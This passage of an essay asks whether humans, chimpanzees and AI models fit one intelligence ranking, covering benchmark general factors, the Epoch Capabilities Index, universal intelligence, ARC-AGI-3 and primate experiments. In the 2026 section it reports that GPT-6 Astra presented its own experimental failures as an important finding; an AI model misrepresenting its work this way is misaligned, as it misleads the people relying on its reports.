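Studies that compare species are more relevant to the staircase. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues used many earlier experiments to estimate the general performance of different groups of primates, and compared these estimates with brain size. Absolute brain size predicted performance better than brain size relative to the body. Great apes have the largest brains of any nonhuman primate, so this supports ranking apes above monkeys.

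A pattern across species can have a different cause from a pattern within one species, and can even run in the opposite direction. Larger mammal species usually live longer than smaller ones, but among dogs the larger breeds die younger. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, makes this point about the primate rankings. Abilities might be correlated across species because they depend on shared mechanisms, as in the usual account of human g, or because the species differ in some unrelated way.

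The ranking also depends on the tests. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* compared baboons and macaques with apes on the same battery and found largely similar results, although the monkeys should have done worse throughout if bigger brains improved every ability. Chimpanzees beat macaques on spatial tasks and tool use, but not on the social tasks. Only 18 monkeys took part, and the battery's designers had human skills in mind, so it may have missed differences that matter among other primates.

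### General factors in AI models

The general factor looks stronger in language models than in people. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a few components capture nearly all the differences between about 100 public models on standard benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. The same year, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor explained about 66 percent of the variation. They called it general achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

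Newer studies mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70 percent, but also kept two others. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90 percent, but used only 19 models and five benchmarks.

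Some of this comes from mixing old and new models. If we tested children aged four to fourteen together, their vocabulary would correlate with their shoe size, because older children know more words and have bigger feet. Similarly, newer models beat older ones at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so release dates explain only a small part of it. He also found a weaker general factor among models released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that specialize in long chains of reasoning, but that comparison included only four of the newer models.

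In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark explained the results best. Scores on the general factor rose steadily with model size. When they ranked the models by this factor instead of by the leaderboard's average score, the order stayed broadly the same, and about 90 percent of the top models they checked stayed in the top tenth. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent remained in the top 1 percent.

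Hardy and colleagues also found signs of a trade-off that a single score would not show. After they allowed for general ability, models whose training had made them better at following instructions tended to do worse at a set of puzzles that require reasoning about stories.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI looked for a second dimension. The first component explained about half of the variation. The second was small and only borderline significant, but models that scored high on it were good at computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

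Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability helps with every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each one separately because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, because in the contingent world the developer's budget would be the common cause. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

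### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most direct attempt to put AI models in a single order. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

This is the Rasch formula from the previous section with one addition, α, which sets how steeply scores on a given benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known results, which in the 2025 paper were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models' capabilities can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took.

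Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit, because doubling every C and D and halving every α leaves the scores unchanged too. Epoch AI sets the zero and the unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

The index seems to capture more than a list of test results. Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Capability scores from the index explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks with enough data to check.

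Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis disagrees in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that the spacing between scores comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. This is the problem of Distance again, but the AI models could still be ranked in the right order.

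The index also leaves some systems out, which is a more serious problem for Order. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, could only play Go, so it would get no score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do. They use one because it is simple and predicts most results well.

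### Can one ranking cover all three?

Even if humans, chimpanzees and language models each have a general factor, the three groups would not necessarily belong in one ranking. Each factor summarizes how the members of one group differ from each other on the tests they took, and the three factors may not measure the same thing. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric* warns that ability scores from statistical models like the Rasch model are relative to the population that produced them, and are not properly comparable with another population's scores even on the same tests.

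Human rankings are so stable because people's abilities tend to rise and fall together, so they are hard to extend to minds with a different mix of strengths. If Ann scores 90 on language and 80 on spatial tasks, and Ben scores 60 and 50, Ann comes first however we weight the two. Many pairs of people are like this. But suppose two minds of different kinds score 90 and 20, and 30 and 70. The first has the higher average, 55 to 50, if both tasks count equally, but the lower one, 43 to 57, if spatial tasks count double. To rank them we have to decide how much each ability matters, and we can't decide that from correlations among humans.

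Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe two views of intelligence. Realists think all intelligent systems approximate the same ideal process, some better than others, which would give us a standard for comparing them. Pluralists think intelligence consists of different solutions to different problems. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has traveled, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest full of obstacles. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism risks making the word "intelligence" useless, because if every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent.

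We can rank some pairs of minds without settling this dispute. If one mind does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher under any weighting of the tasks. Humans come close to this when compared with chimpanzees on most lists of mental tasks. Order is a much stronger claim, because it covers every pair of minds, including pairs in which each mind is far better than the other at something.

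### Scott Alexander's defense

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a looser idea of ranking in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He argues that intelligence exists "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist", as a bundle of useful correlations. He is replying to critics who accused people worried about runaway AI of treating intelligence as a mysterious essence.

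Alexander compares intelligence to physical strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting, but nobody concludes from this that strength isn't real. Alexander says the same of intelligence. Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Beethoven. People's verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the strength of a person's two hands.

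Alexander then extends the idea to animals and machines. Humans beat chimpanzees and cows on both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 beats GPT-2 on both. The animal example is weak, since a cow fails both halves simply because it can't read. The machine example is better, and he supports it with computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that adding computing power and data has worked better than programming human expertise into AI. Alexander thinks brains are similar, in that they are large networks that can learn many things and that perform better across many tasks as they get bigger and better organized.

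One objection is that human abilities correlate largely because humans are built alike. Nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory and language, while AI systems can have completely different parts. GPT-4 might do very well on a written test about soccer but could not play the game, and it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car. The objection is somewhat weaker now that developers have combined text, images and tool use in the same models, and the amount of computation and data behind a model may now play a role similar to that of g in people. It still applies when comparing a chatbot with a self-driving car or a chimpanzee.

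Alexander can accept most of this, because he never claims that every pair of minds can be ranked. He expects future machines to be smarter than humans in many ways, though perhaps not in every way, and points out that humans don't beat chimpanzees at everything either. His case for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than humans at designing computer chips, even if no one could say how its overall intelligence compared with ours.

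## Attempts to define intelligence as one number for any agent

Unlike Alexander's argument, the staircase requires a ranking of every pair of minds. Test scores don't provide one, but a definition of intelligence that applied to any agent, whether ape, person or program, might.

The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his supervisor Marcus Hutter. They wanted an absolute measure because an IQ only shows where someone stands within a group. A relative score makes little sense for machines, which may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude and keep improving.

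### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start with an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make it exact, they treat every situation as a game with many rounds. In each round the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The reward stands for the goal, as food does in an animal experiment. An agent's universal intelligence is then:

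Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length needs a program about as long as itself. The Σ means we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.

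2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter let the simple ones count most. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for expecting simple patterns, as IQ tests do.

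The formula gives sensible rankings for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. A basic learning program, which keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, scores higher. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below the basic learner, because chess is a single complex environment with a tiny weight and Deep Blue fails in almost all others. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent, which no computer could run, that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

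Since the result is a single number, it would give us both Order and Distance, but it might not give us the staircase. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank. They suggest that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain specializes in handling information from our senses.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in, so Legg and Hutter have to pick a "reference machine", an idealized computer that fixes the language. The choice hardly matters for measuring the complexity of long strings, because we can run any program from one machine on another by adding a translator in front of it. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of a string by no more than the length of a translator. If the translator is a hundred bits long, the change is trivial for a string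 of a trillion digits.

In the formula for intelligence, every extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so a difference of a hundred bits can change the weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Suppose two agents do equally well everywhere except in two games. The first agent always gets the full reward in game A and nothing in game B, and the second does the reverse. If the shortest programs for A and B have 3 and 6 bits on one machine, the weights are 1/8 and 1/64, and the first agent counts as more intelligent. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, the second agent counts as more intelligent.

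Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as we choose among simple machines. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They construct a reference machine that gives this environment almost all of the weight. On that machine AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores close to 0, while agents that start with a different action score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores as close to the top as we like on some reference machine.

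These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. We could insist on machines that need only a short translator to and from some machine we trust, but then we have to decide which machine to trust. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is entirely subjective. This may be too pessimistic for comparing a chatbot with a chimpanzee, since nobody would seriously propose a machine that rewards doing nothing. Still, the formula was meant to remove the need to judge which environments matter, and choosing a machine requires that same judgment.

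Others object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even if simple explanations are more likely to be true, it doesn't obviously follow that skill in simple environments should count for more.

The formula also can't be used directly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of everything. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random and testing agents on a sample of them, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Hector Zenil's 2026 test draws on the same theory through algorithmic randomness, the property of having no description much shorter than the thing itself. Any such test is less general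 than the definition, since it can only cover a finite sample.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Chollet thinks AI researchers switch between two ideas of intelligence: success at particular tasks and the ability to adapt to new ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he chose the second and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

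Suppose two programs play chess equally well. One started with only the rules and learned from a thousand games, while the other started with a library of openings and learned from ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent.

Chollet's ARC tests are meant to measure this with puzzles that are new to whoever takes them. The latest version is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out both the goal and the rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, the games require no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

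When the test came out in March 2026, no leading AI model scored even 1 percent, as The Decoder reported. The best was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37 percent. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still at 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The comparison with people is harsher on the models than it looks, because 100 percent for people means that they solved the games, while a model's score also depends on the square of its efficiency. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets roughly a quarter of the credit.

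The gap had disappeared by September, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 99.9 percent. Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. It calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

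By Chollet's kind of measure, an AI model has overtaken the typical person on this set of tasks. Whether it is more efficient overall depends on which resources we count. The run with the top score cost about $19,000. That would be about $140 per game even if the run had covered all 135 games in the benchmark, and it covered fewer. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. Counting actions also leaves out Astra's training and a person's childhood, which happened before the game began. Chollet's definition requires us to take both into account, but there is no agreed way to express them in the same unit.

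It isn't clear what we are scoring, because a model's result can depend heavily on the software used to run it. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Its best score was 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model writes.

### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they don't think anyone can add up the results into one number. To do so, we would have to divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, and choose a rule for combining the scores. One set of choices might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give it a very different number.

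They call the human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". The terms describe how much a mind resembles ours, without ranking either kind higher. In one of their examples, from image recognition, researchers alter a picture so slightly that no person notices, and a program that recognized the original mislabels the new version. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which undercuts the critics' claim that these errors prove such programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody concludes from them that humans lack intelligence.

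The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds humans at some things and falls well short at others. She counts chatbots among them. She warns that we could be caught off guard if we expect a machine that thinks just like us to arrive before superintelligence. The staircase has a machine pass the human step on its way up, but a savant system may never have an ordinary human mix of abilities.

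Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that we seem general to ourselves because we can't see our blind spots. Any decent chess program beats Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest human player in history, so he is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, such as walking and seeing, but left us rather bad at chess.

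Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since the first is about what a brain could learn in principle. The second is about what it manages in practice, which is what a ranking by actual performance has to use.

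### An example with three agents

Some invented scores show how much of a ranking we can save without agreeing on weights:

| | Mathematics | Handling objects | Planning a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI model | 80 | 5 | 50 |
| Newer AI model | 95 | 10 | 65 |
| Person | 40 | 90 | 80 |

The newer model beats the older one at all three tasks, so it comes out ahead whatever the weights. The person is another matter. Suppose we first give mathematics 60 percent of the weight, handling objects 10 percent and planning 30 percent, and then change the weights to 20, 40 and 40 percent:

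| | Weights 60, 10, 30 | Weights 20, 40, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Older AI model | 63.5 | 38 |
| Newer AI model | 77.5 | 49 |
| Person | 57 | 76 |

The person ranks last under the first set of weights and first under the second. Someone hiring a mathematician would prefer the first set, and someone hiring a site manager would prefer the second.

Mathematicians call this a partial order because it ranks some pairs and not others. Even the undisputed rankings depend on the list of tasks being limited. Leike and Hutter prove that if the list includes every computable environment, no agent is at least as good as another in every environment and better in some. Wherever two agents would act differently, we can describe an environment that rewards one choice forever and punishes the other.

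### Uneven profiles in 2026

Today's AI systems have profiles like the ones in the table. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested Astra and five other models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead with an average of 65 percent.

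That doesn't mean they were 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because they may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little space to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The systems did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work that required judgment. Still, Epoch AI had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

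Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. More surprisingly, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the single scale for AI models from the previous section. With a small set of tasks, part of the gap could be chance, but 17 points is a lot for two models with about the same index score.

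IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, another test that covers professional work. The software around a model can also change the ranking. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra outperformed Fable 5.2 in one software environment and trailed it in another on ShellBench, a test of everyday computer tasks. So even for two similar products from the same year, which one is "more intelligent" depends on the test.

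Performance is also uneven within a single job. OpenAI's research agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a model's training, but at only 25 percent of those that involve writing code to run finished models, according to company figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Performance is even more uneven when models have to control a body. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November test in which nine models operated a simulated robot. GPT-6.2 Astra won easily and could play a toy piano, but none of the models got any laundry into the washing machine.

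These gaps can close quickly, as the ARC results show, and they are getting harder to describe. Ethan Mollick's One Useful Thing newsletter post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Mollick still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but says simple errors and made-up facts are no longer the main problem.

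### Superintelligence without a staircase

Someone who worries about superintelligence can accept all of this, because the weights matter much less when one side wins at nearly all of the tasks than when each side wins at a substantial share of them.

Imagine a list of 100 tasks. A machine beats the best humans by 30 points on 99 of them and loses by 60 points on the last, which might be laundry. If laundry has a share w of the total weight, the machine's overall lead is:

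30 × (1 − w) − 60 × w = 30 − 90w

The machine scores higher than us unless laundry gets more than a third of the total weight. With equal weights, laundry would get 1 percent. If we chose the 100 weights at random, with every way of dividing the total equally likely, the chance of laundry getting more than a third would be (2/3)^99, or less than one in 100 quadrillion. People who disagree strongly about what intelligence is would nearly all rank this machine above us.

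The list is open to dispute. If we split laundry, cooking and plumbing into smaller tasks such as gripping, folding and loading, physical work could take up half of the list, and a machine that fails at it would no longer be better at nearly everything. Bostrom's definition allows such disputes because it covers only domains "of interest", and people can be interested in different things. Everyone would call a machine superintelligent if it led by a wide margin on every reasonable list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that we will get such a machine. They think AI is much more likely to surpass us in many areas while we keep an advantage in some.

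This defense justifies the word "superintelligence" but not the staircase. It can rank a machine above humans even when it can't rank two such machines against each other, and it gives no meaning to a claim like Urban's that one of them is two steps above us. Goldfeder and colleagues, who want the field to stop talking about general intelligence, propose a similar goal, AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do useful things that we can't. A system that had learned all of that would outrank us under any weighting of those tasks, even if its designers had never measured its intelligence as a single number.

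## What chimpanzees and humans can and cannot do in experiments

In the staircase argument, we judge the gap between humans and a superintelligence, which nobody has seen, by the seemingly familiar gap between humans and chimpanzees. In decades of psychological experiments, chimpanzees have matched or beaten people at some tasks and failed at others, so the results don't look much like two steps of a staircase. Several of the best-known studies also compare chimpanzees with toddlers, or with students who had never seen the task before.

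### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) first used the Primate Cognition Test Battery to compare apes with children. They gave its 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Later researchers used the battery to look for a general factor in chimpanzees.

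The experiment compared young children with apes to test two explanations of human ability. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should lead by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from each other, the children should lead on social tasks and do about as well as the apes on physical ones. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school, so formal teaching could hardly explain their results.

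These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a hidden reward that changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
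| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The overall scores fit the second explanation very well, but they depend heavily on two tasks. The stick task consisted of a single trial, and without it the children lead on the physical tasks by 73 to 67. Learning from a demonstration had only three trials, yet it makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social lead shrinks from 38 points to 20. They are still further ahead on social tasks than on physical ones, but the contrast is less sharp than in the overall scores.

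Herrmann and colleagues noted that the children did better than both ape species on the three causal tasks that didn't involve handling a tool. The human specialty might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

The study compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. An adult human would presumably get nearly everything right. Herrmann and colleagues think that most of the difference between adult humans and adult chimpanzees comes from what children later learn from other people, and that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

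### Ayumu and the vanishing numerals

The most famous case of a chimpanzee beating humans is Ayumu, who lives at Kyoto University's primate research institute. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) compared him with his mother Ai and nine university students. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared at random places on a touch screen, and white squares soon covered them. Participants then had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals underneath.

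According to Science News' *Chimp Champ*, Ayumu and the students both got about 80 percent of the trials right when the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to search the screen, the students fell to about 40 percent while Ayumu stayed near 80. Ai, another chimpanzee, did worse than the students' average, so Ayumu's result doesn't show that chimpanzees in general are better than humans at this task.

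The chimpanzees also had more practice than the students. Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials and had years of earlier training with numerals on the screen, while each student did one session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79 percent.

Cook and Wilson (2010) went further and trained two students on 200 trials a day, five days a week, for a total of 15,000. By the end the students scored 100 and 98 percent. They had practiced with 650-millisecond displays, but their skill carried over to 210 milliseconds with hardly any practice at that speed. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Cook and Wilson complained that scientists and journalists kept repeating the claim that chimpanzees have better memories despite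 this "basic methodological error".

Ayumu may still outperform people when the test uses nine numerals. In one version, the numerals stay visible until the player touches the first one. Matsuzawa writes in *Primate Memory* that people typically need 10 to 20 seconds to memorize the nine positions, and that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy, even after many repetitions.

Roberts and Quillinan's *The Chimp Challenge* turned the task into an online game to look for better human players, and about 170 people took part. With five numerals, 66 of them came within five percentage points of Ayumu, although the game was easier in one respect, because it always used the consecutive numerals 1 to 5. With nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, the best player scored only 18 percent. That player had 174 attempts at this level, far less practice than Ayumu, so we don't know how much of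 the remaining difference would disappear with training.

We use working memory to remember a glimpsed screen, but also to hold several things in mind while we reason about them. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) reviewed the evidence in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and estimated that chimpanzees can hold two items, give or take one. The traditional estimate for humans is seven, give or take two. That would put chimpanzees level with children of four or five.

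Chimpanzees do better on other tasks. In one experiment, 13 zoo chimpanzees looked for food in a set of containers and had to remember which ones they had already searched. Some remembered at least their last four choices, and SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* compares their performance to that of seven-year-old children.

### Competitive games

Chimpanzees have also done better than humans in a simple strategy game. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), pairs of chimpanzees chose Left or Right on touch screens. One player, the Matcher, won food if the choices were the same, and the other, the Mismatcher, won if they differed.

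Suppose the Matcher gets three pieces of food for matching on Left but only one for matching on Right, while the Mismatcher's reward is always the same. If the Mismatcher chooses Right half the time, the Matcher does best by always going Left, and the Mismatcher can then win every round by going Right. Neither player can gain by changing strategy only when the Mismatcher makes Left and Right equally good for the Matcher. If q is how often the Mismatcher chooses Right, that happens when:

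3 × (1 − q) = 1 × q

So q is 0.75, and the Matcher should choose each side half the time. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Strangely, changing the Matcher's rewards changes how the Mismatcher should play, but not how the Matcher should play.

Martin and colleagues used three games, in which the Mismatcher should choose Right 50, 75 and 80 percent of the time at equilibrium. The chimpanzees chose it 50, 73 and 79 percent of the time. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played the third game and missed the equilibrium by an average of 13.5 percentage points, while the chimpanzees missed by two. The chimpanzees were also closer than the people in their first 400 trials, the number the people had played.

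Martin and colleagues suggest that humans partly gave up a talent for tracking rivals in exchange for language, while chimpanzees kept it and practice it from childhood. One game that both species played is weak evidence for this, and they call the conclusion tentative. The chimpanzees played against their own mothers or children, while the people played against strangers. Nobody was allowed to talk, which removed a human strength. The analysis showing that chimpanzees learned faster from their opponents' choices left out the quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which players strongly favored one side of the screen.

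Playing close to the equilibrium also doesn't require much insight into the opponent's mind. A player can get there by tracking the opponent's recent moves and responding to them. And against an opponent with a predictable habit, a player wins the most food by leaving the equilibrium to exploit that habit.

### A difference of degree or of kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, however large, is one of degree. Ranking both species on a single staircase requires something close to this view, but Urban's chimpanzee seems to differ from us in kind, because it can never grasp that anyone built the skyscraper.

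The psychologist Daniel Povinelli is one of the strongest critics of Darwin's view. In *Of apes & men* (2004), he proposes that chimpanzees form many of the same concepts as we do about things they can observe, such as trees, faces and threats, but none about things they can't, such as forces, beliefs and gods. If he is right, a chimpanzee that deceives a rival is predicting what the rival will do without any idea that the rival has thoughts.

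In one of Povinelli's experiments, a chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two people, one with a blindfold over her eyes and the other with one over her mouth. Two-year-old children gestured to the person who could see them, but the chimpanzees showed no preference. Povinelli had once expected any differences between the species to be trivial, but says more than two hundred studies changed his mind.

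The usual test for an understanding of belief is a story about two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Asked where Sally will look for the marble, a child who understands false beliefs will say the basket. Apes can't answer such questions, so Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed them films in 2016 and tracked their eyes. In the films, a person searched for an object or an attacker that had moved while the person wasn't looking. The apes tended to look first at the place where the person wrongly believed it to be. Bugnyar (2017) points out in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* that this method was developed for infants who can't yet speak.

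In a second study, *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, apes had to act instead of just watching. Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) found that apes as a group treated a person differently depending on whether that person's belief was true or false.

Povinelli could reply that the apes had merely learned that people look for things where they last saw them. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some apes had learned from their own experience that they couldn't see through it, and others that they could. When a person stood behind the barrier, only the first group expected the person to have missed what happened on the other side. Both groups watched the same scene, so a rule about visible behavior would not easily explain the difference. Still, expecting where someone will look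 is a much simpler ability than explaining why Sally is mistaken.

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Povinelli joined Derek Penn and Keith Holyoak in arguing for a broader discontinuity. They accept that animals notice relations between things, such as two shapes being the same, but argue that animals cannot reason about relations between relations. People do this when they see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn and his colleagues think this ability explains much of what is special about human language, tool use and understanding of other minds.

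Later evidence makes the line look less absolute. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) reports that apes usually fail at such comparisons, but so do most children under five. Chimpanzees can succeed once they have learned tokens for "same" and "different", much as young children do better when given a word for the relation. Crows and their relatives have also passed simple versions.

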